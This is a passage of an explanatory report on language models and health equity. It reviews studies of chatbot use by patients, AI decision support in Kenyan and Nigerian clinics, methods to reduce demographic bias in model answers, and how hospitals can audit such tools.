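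The substitution argument is stronger when an institution makes the choice. If a clinic closes its nurse advice line because patients can ask a chatbot, patients who can pay for a private appointment lose less than those who can't. Cheap chatbots might also make it easier for governments to put off hiring clinicians. Patient surveys can't detect either effect, so the lack of survey evidence for them is not very reassuring.

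### The case that language models can narrow gaps

*Using Large Language Models to Promote Health Equity*, an article in the journal NEJM AI, states the optimistic position in its title. The strongest version of the argument is that access to medical knowledge is very unequal, and language models make that knowledge easier to get. A well-off patient with a worrying lab result can call a doctor or a friend who is a doctor. A patient who works nights and has no regular doctor can now get an explanation in plain words at 3 a.m., and keep asking for a simpler one until it makes sense. Because the well-off patient already had most of this help, the other patient should gain more.

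Surveys give some support to the idea that these tools can narrow gaps in care. Yam reports that 22 percent of US adults use chatbots to get health information at little or no cost, and 18 percent use them for topics they are uncomfortable talking about. Translation may also help patients whose language the clinic's staff don't speak.

The case for using language models to narrow gaps in care is strongest where clinicians are scarcest. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, point out that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They also cite an estimate that 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. If that is right,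 better advice for the staff who see these patients could save many lives, even without new clinics.

Evidence that plain-language answers help less educated patients is limited. In *DiaGuide-LLM*, people rated answers about diabetes from GPT-4o and from health professionals. Those with the least education and those with at least four years of higher education both rated GPT-4o's answers significantly higher than the professionals', while the group in between showed no significant difference. A benefit to both the least and most educated wouldn't narrow the gap between them, and people can also prefer an answer without understanding it any better.

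Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026), in *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, found a contrasting pattern when they showed 224 people in Germany two answers to a question from a health forum, one from a physiotherapist and one from ChatGPT-4. About 86 percent rated ChatGPT's answer as more empathetic overall, and the odds of doing so were 1.86 times higher for each step up in education. Education made no significant difference to how understandable people found the answers.

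ChatGPT's answer was also much longer than the physiotherapist's (about 290 words compared with 55), and participants always saw it second. Only 13 of the 224 participants had left school with a lower or intermediate certificate and no further qualification, so the study provides very little evidence about people with little formal education, the group the optimistic argument is about.

*Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* used a stronger design, with two randomized experiments on explanations of treatment apps for insomnia and nicotine dependence. But the researchers didn't record participants' education, income or health literacy, and they asked whether people felt they understood the text instead of testing their understanding.

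### Lay people with a chatbot

A chatbot can only help a patient who describes the problem well enough and then acts sensibly on the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read a medical scenario as if it were happening to them, chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, often the National Health Service's.

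| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Compared with the control group | Significantly worse | No significant difference |

Much of the loss happened in the conversation. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers sampled, the participant's first message left out necessary information. The models' replies still included a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, but many participants left it out of their final answer. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Of two people who described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

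If people with less schooling leave out more details, or find it harder to pick the right suggestion from several, chatbots will help them least. Bean and colleagues recorded participants' education and English fluency and tested whether these distorted the results, but their main findings are averages over everyone, so they don't show whether participants with less schooling benefited least. All participants spoke English and belonged to an online research panel, so the study probably missed the people most likely to struggle. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing details.

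In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested whether a symptom chatbot is more accurate when it asks for more information. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of the chatbot. One version followed the user's lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before listing possible diagnoses, using either standard medical questions or questions the model chose itself. These four versions were about 28 percent more accurate on average, counting a list as accurate if the right diagnosis was in its top five.

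This result is the most promising for equity in any of the lay-user studies, because an interview makes the answer depend less on what the patient knows to mention. The researchers also checked whether the chatbot was accurate only for people who own fitness trackers. Its accuracy was 72.6 percent in a general US panel of 1,509 people and 77.7 percent among the Fitbit users.

But the study measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list, and Bean's participants were often shown the right condition and didn't use it. The researchers could also check the list only for the 1,228 Fitbit users who reported a diagnosis from a health professional. People who use a chatbot because they can't see a clinician are therefore the hardest to include in the accuracy figures.

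Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested a chatbot that helps patients prepare for an appointment. It asks about the visit, explains what to expect and builds a list of questions for the doctor. Afterward, 73.8 percent of its users felt prepared, compared with 57.0 percent of users of a basic chatbot running on the same model.

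Of the 5,960 people the researchers randomized, 802 contributed conversations to the analysis. All were English-speaking adults who had an Android phone and the Google Health app and had said they wanted to prepare for a doctor's visit. If a tool like this works, it mainly helps people who already have a doctor.

### Trials in clinics with few doctors

The best evidence from understaffed clinics comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and an internship, instead of a physician. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes in the background during the visit. It shows green for no concern, yellow for something to consider, and red for a serious problem. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes'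 to clinicians*, a Penda clinician credits the tool with helping her catch a child's illness she would otherwise have missed.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed visit notes for mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, or one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff of Penda and OpenAI ran the study.

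Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomized trial in the same network, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a patient who came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group.

Adjusting for clinic and clinician reversed the direction of the result, giving an odds ratio of 0.77 in favor of AI (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The two figures can differ because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 329 AI visits and 24 control visits. The adjusted estimate amounts to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

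The trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was ambitious. But the officers' notes improved, and reviewers were more likely to judge the officers' diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate.

A Nigerian study gives a reason to be careful with results based on notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, worked in two private clinics in Kano with community health workers, who often act as the main provider in rural areas. The study had an unusually good design:

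1. A health worker saw the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. A language model gave feedback on the plan, and the worker could revise it.
3. A physician examined and treated the same patient independently.
4. The physician then compared the worker's original and revised plans with the patient in mind, without knowing which was which.

The workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients and found the feedback helpful. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The effect on laboratory testing was also mixed. The feedback led workers to drop malaria tests that would have come back negative, but to add tests for anemia and urinary infections that came back negative.

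Anyone who judges care by written records may overestimate what the model adds, and the error reductions in Korom's study come from such records. This is partly because a model can't correct for a symptom that nobody wrote down. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had noted, its feedback improved but still closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians'.

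Of these studies, this one also comes closest to measuring a gap in care directly. Patients who see a health worker because there is no doctor get worse plans than patients who see a doctor, and the model did little to change that. The study ran in early 2025, so a newer model might do better.

A lack of electronic records and technical staff is a bigger obstacle to using such tools in poor clinics than cost is. In the Kenyan trial, the model cost $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient. But Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and had its own technical and quality teams. Clinicians used an early version of AI Consult in only about 60 percent of visits, so Penda rebuilt it to run automatically. A public clinic with paper records couldn't simply copy Penda's setup. However, Agweyu and colleagues think a clinic with lower standards to begin with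 might benefit more than Penda did.

### Why an average benefit doesn't show a narrower gap

As the earlier example of discharge instructions showed, a gap can widen even when every group improves. With chatbots, what a group gains depends both on how many of its members use the tool and on how much each user benefits:

average gain for a group = share who use the tool × average gain per user

In the Pew survey, 48 percent of upper-income adults and 28 percent of lower-income adults used chatbots for health. If every user gained equally, upper-income adults would gain 1.7 times as much on average (48 ÷ 28), and the gap would widen. The gap would narrow only if each lower-income user gained more than 1.7 times as much as each upper-income user. They could well gain that much if their alternative is no advice at all, but they may not if the way they write gets them worse answers or they have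 nobody to check the answers with. Polls measure how many people in each income group use chatbots, but almost nobody has measured how much users in each group gain.

| Study | What it measured | Patient or user groups it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues | Treatment failure | Age and sex; no evidence that the effect differed |
| Bean and colleagues | Correct decisions | Sex |
| Tan and colleagues | Feeling prepared | Age and sex |
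| *DiaGuide-LLM* | Ratings of answers | Education |
| Schulz and colleagues | Ratings of answers | Age, sex, education and native language |

The studies that compared people by education measured only which answer they preferred, while those that measured health or decisions didn't report results by education or income. Tan's comparison by age and sex is also weaker than it looks, because it shows which users felt better prepared overall but not which users gained more from the structured chatbot than from the basic one.

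Part of the reason is statistical. If researchers split a trial's patients into a richer half and a poorer half, the difference in benefit between the halves has twice the standard error of the overall benefit, because each half has only half the data. Measuring that difference as precisely as the overall benefit takes four times as many patients. The Kenyan trial enrolled nearly 10,000 people, and its results didn't settle whether there was a benefit on average. A similar trial would need about 40,000 to compare rich and poor patients with even that precision.

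## Can developers reduce unequal answers by changing prompts, inputs or training?

Developers can try to stop a model from giving some patients worse answers in three ways. They can change the prompt, for example by telling the model to ignore the patient's race. They can change the input by deleting identity details or rewriting the patient's account before the model answers. Or they can train the model further so that it treats similar patients alike. A hospital can often change the prompt or input itself, but training usually requires an open model or the developer's help.

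Developers would do well to check whether a model's answers are unequal before trying to correct them. Young and Matthews found almost no difference by race or sex in 17 models' answers about treating pain. Trying to correct for that bias would have had little to fix and could have made the answers worse.

### Prompts, rewriting and fixed forms compared

Singh and colleagues tested several remedies on the exam cases they had retold in patients' voices, which models answered less accurately than the clinical versions. These were the main ones:

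- **Ignore the voice.** A standing instruction tells the model to focus on the clinical facts and disregard the patient's language, health literacy and culture.
- **Reason first.** The model works through each option step by step before it answers.
- **Rewrite first.** The model turns the patient's account into a short third-person case in medical language. It then answers from the rewritten case without seeing the original.
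- **Fixed form.** The model fills in fields such as age, main complaint, symptoms and lab results, then answers from the form alone.

| Remedy (average of 11 models) | Accuracy, clinical voice | Accuracy, patient voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Ignore the voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Reason first | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Reason first and ignore the voice | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
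| Rewrite first | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |
| Fixed form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |

Telling the models to ignore the voice removed 14 percent of the gap, and adding step-by-step reasoning raised this to 22 percent. Reasoning alone improved accuracy for every voice, but it didn't significantly narrow the gap in any of the 11 models. Rewriting halved the gap and raised accuracy for the patient voices by 3.9 points. In the case of the shopkeeper with dementia, 8 of the 11 models got the cultural version right after rewriting it, up from 2.

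Some of this gain came from the test's design. After a rewrite, the model received the exam's own question sentence instead of the patient's version. In the 207 cases where both patient accounts already contained the exam's sentence, rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 points in the other cases.

Rewriting also introduced errors. About a third of the rewritten patient accounts gave a numeric age that the patient hadn't stated, typically about eight years off. Models added a vital sign, lab value or dose that wasn't in the account in 29 percent of rewrites of the socioeconomic voice and 19 percent of rewrites of the cultural voice. They also omitted facts, keeping 96 percent of those in clinical accounts but only 84 and 81 percent of those in the two patient voices. About one in five patient-voice answers that had been right became wrong after rewriting, although more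 changed from wrong to right.

Singh and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the patient's own words visible to the clinician and allowing the rewrite to include only values found in the original. Rewriting also depends on a model that follows instructions well. The researchers excluded a twelfth model, one tuned for medicine, from the averages because it rarely produced a usable rewrite or form.

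### Levelling up and levelling down

A remedy levels up when it closes a gap by improving answers for the worse-served group. It levels down when it closes the gap by making answers worse for the better-served group. The size of the gap can't distinguish the two, but the accuracy figures can:

narrowing of the gap = points gained by the patient voices + points lost by the clinical voice

With the instruction to ignore the voice, the patient voices gained 0.1 points and the clinical voice lost 1.3, so nearly all of the narrowing came from worse results for the clinical voice. With rewriting, the patient voices gained 3.9 points and the clinical voice lost 1.2, so about three quarters of the narrowing came from better results for the patient voices.

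The fixed form lowered accuracy for everyone, by 3.2 points for the patient voices and 8.1 points for the clinical voice, which halved the gap. A hospital that measured only the gap would rate the form about as highly as rewriting, even though patients would get more wrong answers with the form than with no intervention. The form probably did badly because it lost information. It kept only 72 to 80 percent of the facts and had no field for exposures or for remedies the patient had already taken.

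The patient voices scored about the same with rewriting as with the combined prompt (58.6 and 58.7 percent). The gap is smaller with rewriting only because the clinical voice scored three points lower than with the combined prompt. Between these two options, the combined prompt would be better for patients overall, unless equality matters for its own sake. A developer could also rewrite the account and then have the model reason about it, which Singh and colleagues suggest but didn't test.

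### Prompts tested on leading models

That experiment used small models. In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) tested six leading models of late 2025 with an "inoculation" prompt. The prompt instructed the model to imagine that the irrelevant facts were different, then to answer as if they had been removed.

The researchers wrote two epilepsy cases, each with a rich and a poor version. In the first, a 32-year-old with a normal brain scan and EEG has collapsed and shaken uncontrollably three times. The patient is either a male banker from Texas or an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes. The researchers counted epilepsy as the right diagnosis. In the second case, a patient on epilepsy medication has had another seizure, and the right answer was to adjust the medication. Each model answered each version ten times with the prompt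 and ten times without it.

| Percent correct, rich / poor patient | Diagnosis, no prompt | Diagnosis, with prompt | Treatment, no prompt | Treatment, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 70 / 0 | 80 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 70 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 20 | 70 / 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
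| Grok 4.1 | 60 / 0 | 10 / 20 | 10 / 30 | 30 / 0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 0 / 10 | 20 / 0 |
| Average | 58 / 13 | 68 / 42 | 63 / 38 | 67 / 58 |

On average, the gap fell from 45 to 27 points for diagnosis and from 25 to 8 for treatment, and accuracy rose, but results varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 closed the gap almost completely by improving accuracy for the patients they had served worse. Grok's diagnosis gap closed mainly because the model stopped diagnosing the banker correctly, and Claude Sonnet's treatment gap closed partly because accuracy fell for the patients it had served better. The diagnosis gap widened in three of the six models. Claude Opus started with no diagnosis gap only because it misdiagnosed every patient.

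Two invented cases are little evidence for any conclusion. The versions also differ in the patient's sex, not only in wealth, and seizures that look like epilepsy but have a psychological cause are more common in women. Some of the diagnosis gap may therefore reflect sex, which a neurologist would consider somewhat relevant when the tests are normal.

More reasoning only partly reduced the effect of stigmatizing language in clinicians' notes. Huang and colleagues tested nine models on invented notes about four conditions, including sickle cell disease and fibromyalgia. A single stigmatizing sentence shifted the models toward less care. The researchers then tried two remedies on the most biased model for each condition. Increasing the model's reasoning reduced the bias, but less so as the number of stigmatizing phrases grew. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked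 less well than increasing its reasoning.

The two kinds of text pose different problems, even though this result seems to conflict with Singh's. A patient's account contains the facts in unfamiliar wording, whereas a stigmatizing note may have replaced them with a judgment. One of Huang's pairs contrasts "range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" with "poor effort with range of motion testing." A model given only the second phrase can't recover the fact that the patient was in pain, however neutrally it rewrites the sentence. This is probably part of why rewriting did worse in Huang's study, though Huang and colleagues instead suggest that models struggle to recognize stigmatizing language.

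### Prompts that ask for attention to diversity

Some guidance on clinical AI recommends nearly the opposite, asking the model to consider diversity and equity. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, tested a side effect of such prompts. They gave 47 models 2,000 medical questions, each in four versions. Three versions had an added sentence, which was about equity, about good clinical practice in general, or nonsense. The fourth had no added sentence.

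With the equity sentence, the share of answers that mentioned demographic details missing from the question rose from 0.7 to 33.1 percent. It rose in all 47 models, while the nonsense sentence had no effect. Depending on the phrasing, the rate ranged from 14 to 56 percent. The four leading commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 49 percent, the highest of any class, possibly because they follow instructions more closely.

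Most of the additions were harmless on an exam. In 91 percent of cases, the model made a general remark about a population without attributing anything to the patient. But the added details changed the answer in 2.4 percent of responses, nearly always to a wrong one. In one question, a 40-year-old woman has painless neck swelling and symptoms of an overactive thyroid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly chose silent thyroiditis under the other three conditions. With the equity sentence, it discussed disease rates in Black and Hispanic women and chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis, although the question didn't mention her race.

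The 2.4 percent figure probably overstates the damage, because overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, from 72.8 to 72.0 percent. Either the prompt also corrected some answers, or some of the errors that the AI judge attributed to the added details would have happened anyway. The study didn't measure whether the prompt made answers fairer, so any benefit is unknown.

### Removing identity details

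Deleting the patient's identity from the text seems safer than asking a model to ignore it, but the remaining details can still reveal it. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) describes using software to remove gender from a patient's message by changing every pronoun to "they" and replacing words such as "woman" with neutral ones. One of its sample inputs describes a 47-year-old female with invasive ductal carcinoma, the most common type of breast cancer. Even without the word "female," the diagnosis makes it very likely that the patient is a woman.

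Race is also hard to remove. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, studied discharge summaries from Black and White patients, only 4.3 percent of which mentioned race. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a particular idea. In two small Gemma models from Google, one feature responded to "African American" but also to cocaine and incarceration. If one Black and one White patient were picked at random, this feature would be stronger for the Black patient 63 percent of the time in one model and 72 percent in the other, compared with 50 percent by chance.

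Ahsan and Wallace then switched off the race features inside the model. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, this reduced the share who were Black from 88 to 46 percent, while a prompt warning against stereotypes reduced it to 64 percent. But when the models judged cases, mostly from real hospital notes, switching off the features had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that race is mixed up with medical concepts in such tasks, so removing one would damage the other.

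A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better, significantly reducing the racial difference in four of five tests. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, the model overcorrected and became more likely to flag possible abuse in White patients.

The same study gives a reason not to rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal bias. When the researchers artificially strengthened the feature for Black identity, the models became much more likely to predict that a patient would turn belligerent. None of the explanations mentioned race, and one cited the patient's stress and medication instead.

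### Further training on preferred answers

Training can change how a model answers without an extra instruction in every prompt. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, used a second model, Google's Gemini, as a teacher:

1. The teacher answers a medical question that contains no identity details. This becomes the reference answer.
2. The teacher adds a randomly chosen gender, race or ethnicity to the question without changing its medical content.
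3. The model in training answers the new question twice.
4. Software measures which of the two answers is closer in meaning to the reference. The closer one wins.
5. Training makes the winning answer more likely and the losing one less likely.

For each pair of answers, the last step minimizes this quantity:

loss = −log σ(*a* − *b* − *γ*)

Here *a* and *b* measure how likely the model is to write the winning and the losing answer, adjusted for length, and *γ* is the amount by which *a* should exceed *b*. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is large when *b* is greater than *a* and shrinks as *a* increases relative to *b*.

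The researchers trained four small open models on about 1,500 questions. Differences between groups then shrank on tests of pain treatment, referral and triage, with no major loss of accuracy on 500 research questions. The method worked nearly as well when each model acted as its own teacher, so it may also help developers who can't use a stronger model as the teacher.

However, the winning answer is only the one closer to the reference, and may be no fairer than the other. The software that compares meanings may also miss a small but dangerous difference, as it does with translations. The pain test was again Q-Pain, which can't show how the trained models handle harder cases.

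Ji, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models*, instead trained models to represent a case in nearly the same way with or without a social fact, such as low income. On exam questions, errors fell for almost every group. For low-income patients, the error rate of one version of Llama 3 fell from 18.4 to 12.7 percent. The results were much worse when the models matched patients with clinical trials. The same model's score for disabled patients fell from 79.1 to 59.9 percent, and another model's score for low-income patients fell from 73.4 to 56.7 percent. Disability can affect whether someone qualifies for a trial, so a model that has learned to ignore it may match patients badly, though the study doesn't establish that this caused the lower scores.

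Ordinary training can also create the problem. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. This training made their small general-purpose model more helpful, but it also made its answers differ more between otherwise identical prompts about women and men, or Black and White people. One cause was the scoring model, which gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a White or male person.

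Their best remedy takes the answers written for a man, changes the gendered words, and scores them under the woman's prompt alongside the answers written for her. Training then penalizes any difference between the two average scores. The same steps are applied with the genders reversed. Bias still grew, but more slowly. Another remedy did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests but badly on free-form answers, where it inserted needless remarks about identity. Most tests of medical bias use fixed choices, so they could miss this fault.

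In at least some medical tasks, training can narrow gaps between groups by improving results for the worse-served groups rather than worsening them for others. *EQPO* (2025) gives more weight to groups with little training data. It reduced the largest accuracy gap between groups by 42.7 percent in one model, and in another it narrowed disparities while raising accuracy scores. Those models interpret medical images, so the results may not carry over to written replies.

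### The cost of ignoring identity

All these methods require someone to decide which facts are irrelevant. Poulain and colleagues warn developers to check each training question for justified differences first, since a question about pregnancy complications makes no sense for a man. Ahsan and Wallace similarly argue that forcing a model to give every racial group the same results could make it miss relevant medical features. In *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical answers, faults include stereotyping and advice that is unsafe or unsuitable because of a patient's age, pregnancy, disability or social circumstances.

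Social facts are the hardest to classify because their relevance depends on the task. Homelessness worsened triage decisions in the Dallas study, but it matters when planning a patient's care after discharge. A hospital could hide housing status when a model judges urgency and restore it when the model writes discharge instructions. None of the studies above tested this approach.

Even the rewriting method, which otherwise looks promising, discards facts of this kind. Singh's prompt tells the model to leave out money worries, insurance and family pressures. In the socioeconomic version of the dementia case, the shopkeeper says he put off coming in because each copay costs him a week's profit. This strongly affects whether he will come back for follow-up or fill a prescription, but a model loses no marks on the exam for omitting it because it has no bearing on his diagnosis.

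Demir and colleagues took a more selective approach, sorting prompts into those where identity shouldn't change the answer, those where it must, and those where either is acceptable. When they applied their remedies only to the first kind, answers that should take identity into account didn't get worse. They acknowledge that people can dispute the labels. A medical version would need clinicians and patients to agree on thousands of them.

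### Tests on current models and real patients

Researchers have tested few of these remedies on leading models, and none of the studies followed real patients.

| Remedy | Most advanced models tested | Test material |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to ignore irrelevant facts (Bhansali and colleagues) | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | Two invented cases |
| Prompt to consider equity (Mardian and Liu) | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exam and research questions |
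| More reasoning, or neutral rewriting of notes (Huang and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3.5 | Invented notes |
| Rewriting the patient's account (Singh and colleagues) | Open models with up to 24 billion parameters | Retold exam cases |
| Switching off race features (Ahsan and Wallace) | Gemma 2 | Real hospital notes and written cases |
| Training on preferred answers (Poulain and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Written cases |

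Models more capable than any of these now exist, and Bhansali's results suggest that a prompt that improves one model's answers can make another's worse. A hospital would therefore have to repeat the test on its own tool, and again whenever the vendor changes the model. The hospital's prompts also don't help patients who ask a chatbot at home, where only the chatbot's developer can build in a remedy.

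## What do bias audits and ethical evaluations catch, and who carries them out?

A hospital can run a bias audit, a planned check of whether its tool's outputs or errors differ between groups of patients. An ethical evaluation is broader and covers who benefits from the tool, who had a say in it, and whether the hospital should use it at all. *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* points out that hospitals have no standard procedure to follow and that many lack the staff to evaluate AI properly.

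### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants to switch on a tool that drafts replies to portal messages. Its staff could piece together an audit from methods that researchers have published:

1. Choose the groups and the harms. The hospital might pick Medicaid patients and patients with limited English proficiency, since similar patients in Boston were less likely to get a prompt reply. The worst harm is probably a draft that fails to tell someone with an urgent problem to come in. A draft that ignores half the question is also a harm.
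2. Build the cases. Staff take a few hundred real messages, remove anything that identifies the patient and add extra emergencies, because a random sample would contain very few. They write a second version of each message that differs only in the trait under test, plus a harmless rewording to measure the noise floor.
3. Run the messages through the tool exactly as the hospital will use it, with the same model version, prompt and access to the chart.
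4. Have people rate the drafts without knowing which version of the message each one answers. They should also rate replies that staff wrote without the tool. Otherwise the hospital can't tell whether the tool widens a gap or narrows it.
5. Compare the results with a threshold that the hospital set before the test.
6. Act on the result. The hospital can change the prompt, switch the tool off for some kinds of message or refuse to buy it. Somebody needs the authority to do this, and it helps to name them before the results come in.
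7. Repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or the hospital changes the prompt, and check a sample of live drafts in between.

A hospital can easily get the threshold wrong by setting it after seeing the results. Suppose staff test 400 pairs of messages, each with one version in fluent English and one in the English of someone still learning it. In 22 pairs, the tool misses urgent advice only for the learner, and in 10 pairs only for the fluent writer. The gap is 12 in 400, or 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 5.8. The tool fails if the hospital decided beforehand that it must be able to rule out a gap of more than 5 points, because the interval extends above 5. If the hospital waits until it has the results to decide, someone will argue that the tool passes because the measured gap is under 5 points.

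### Google's toolbox

Much of the current method for writing test questions and rating the answers comes from Google. In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) defined the biases raters should look for, wrote questions to elicit them and tried both on Med-PaLM 2, then Google's medical language model. Raters in earlier tests of the model had answered only one question about demographic bias. The toolbox covers six dimensions of bias, which the team developed by consulting nine US-based equity experts, holding a focus group with five physicians and reviewing the model's failures.

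| Dimension of bias | Example from the toolbox |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate for some groups | An answer about joint health wrongly states that young people are not at risk |
| Leaves out some groups | An answer about incontinence covers only women who have given birth |
| Stereotypes | An answer about someone who chooses an unmedicated birth uses a stereotyped term for such a person |
| Omits structural causes | An answer mentions a group's later cancer diagnoses but not its access to testing |
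| Accepts a biased premise | An answer about heart disease lets a derogatory stereotype in the question stand |
| Withholds information or resources | The model answers a malaria question well for one group and refuses for another |

The team also released EquityMedQA, a collection of 4,619 adversarial questions, written to make a model fail. Some are openly offensive and full of typos, while others are well-intentioned but could still draw a biased answer. One set covers tropical diseases. Med-PaLM 2 generated 3,558 of the questions as variations on 121 that it had already answered in a way at least one physician considered biased. This makes a large test easier to build, but raters generally found less bias in answers to these questions than in answers to questions that people had written.

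Raters either judged one answer alone, compared two answers to the same question, or compared answers to two questions that differed in one detail, such as the patient's race. In the last case, they first said whether the ideal answers should differ. This step separates medically justified differences from unjustified ones, which a flip rate can't do.

The raters were 11 physicians, 9 health equity experts and 262 members of the public. The equity experts saw bias in only 3.0 percent of answers to ordinary health questions, a lower rate than for the adversarial questions.

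| Share of answers or pairs rated as biased | Physicians | Equity experts |
|---|---|---|
| EquityMedQA questions | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Mix of 140 non-adversarial and 100 adversarial questions | 7.8% | 22.0% |
| Hand-written pairs that differ in one detail | 12.7% | 18.3% |

Physicians and equity experts differed clearly only on the mixed set, where physicians reported about a third as much bias as the experts did. Consumers rated only the mixed set, and they reported more bias than either group of professionals. Younger consumers reported more than older ones, and Black consumers more than White ones. There is no reference standard for bias, so no one can say which group of raters was right. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that consumers bring a wider range of perspectives, but may also report bias as a precaution when a question is beyond their expertise.

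The raters did badly on the few questions that had a clear right answer. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated the myth that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness, only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended adjusting kidney function calculations for race, an adjustment that newer recommended formulas have dropped.

An audit's result can therefore depend on how many raters read each answer and how the auditors combine their votes. Suppose raters judge independently, and each has a 20 percent chance of spotting a flaw like the skin myth and a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging a fair answer.

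| Rule for flagging an answer | Chance of catching the flaw | Chance of flagging a fair answer |
|---|---|---|
| One rater reads it and flags it | 20% | 5% |
| At least one of five flags it | 67% | 23% |
| At least three of five flag it | 6% | 0.1% |

A majority vote here misses the flaw 94 percent of the time, even though it looks rigorous. Collecting every answer that anyone flags and then having the raters discuss them would make more sense. In the toolbox study, most answers had only one rater from each professional group.

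The raters also compared Med-PaLM 2's answers to ordinary questions with physicians' answers. They usually saw no difference in bias, but when they did, they more often judged the model's answer less biased, which an audit of the model's answers alone could not show.

### Later tests

Med-PaLM 2 is long out of date, but researchers still use the approach, often for one specialty or one group of patients. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, three palliative care physicians rated GPT-4o's answers to adversarial questions about topics such as pain management and where patients prefer to die. The questions varied the patient's ethnicity, age and diagnosis. Specialists should be better at spotting poor answers in their own field, but a panel of three physicians lacks the mix of raters that made the toolbox informative. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large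 language models* (Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues, 2025) focused on LGBTQIA+ patients.

Other researchers have tried to avoid the expense of human raters. *FairMedQA* (2025) uses exam-style questions with known right answers, so software can score a model's accuracy for each group. It rewrites the patient descriptions to trigger bias instead of just swapping "male" for "female," and found accuracy gaps 15 percent larger on average than those found by an older test that only swaps the label. Because the descriptions are designed to trigger bias, the gaps are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. A test of right answers also can't detect a condescending tone or a missing explanation.

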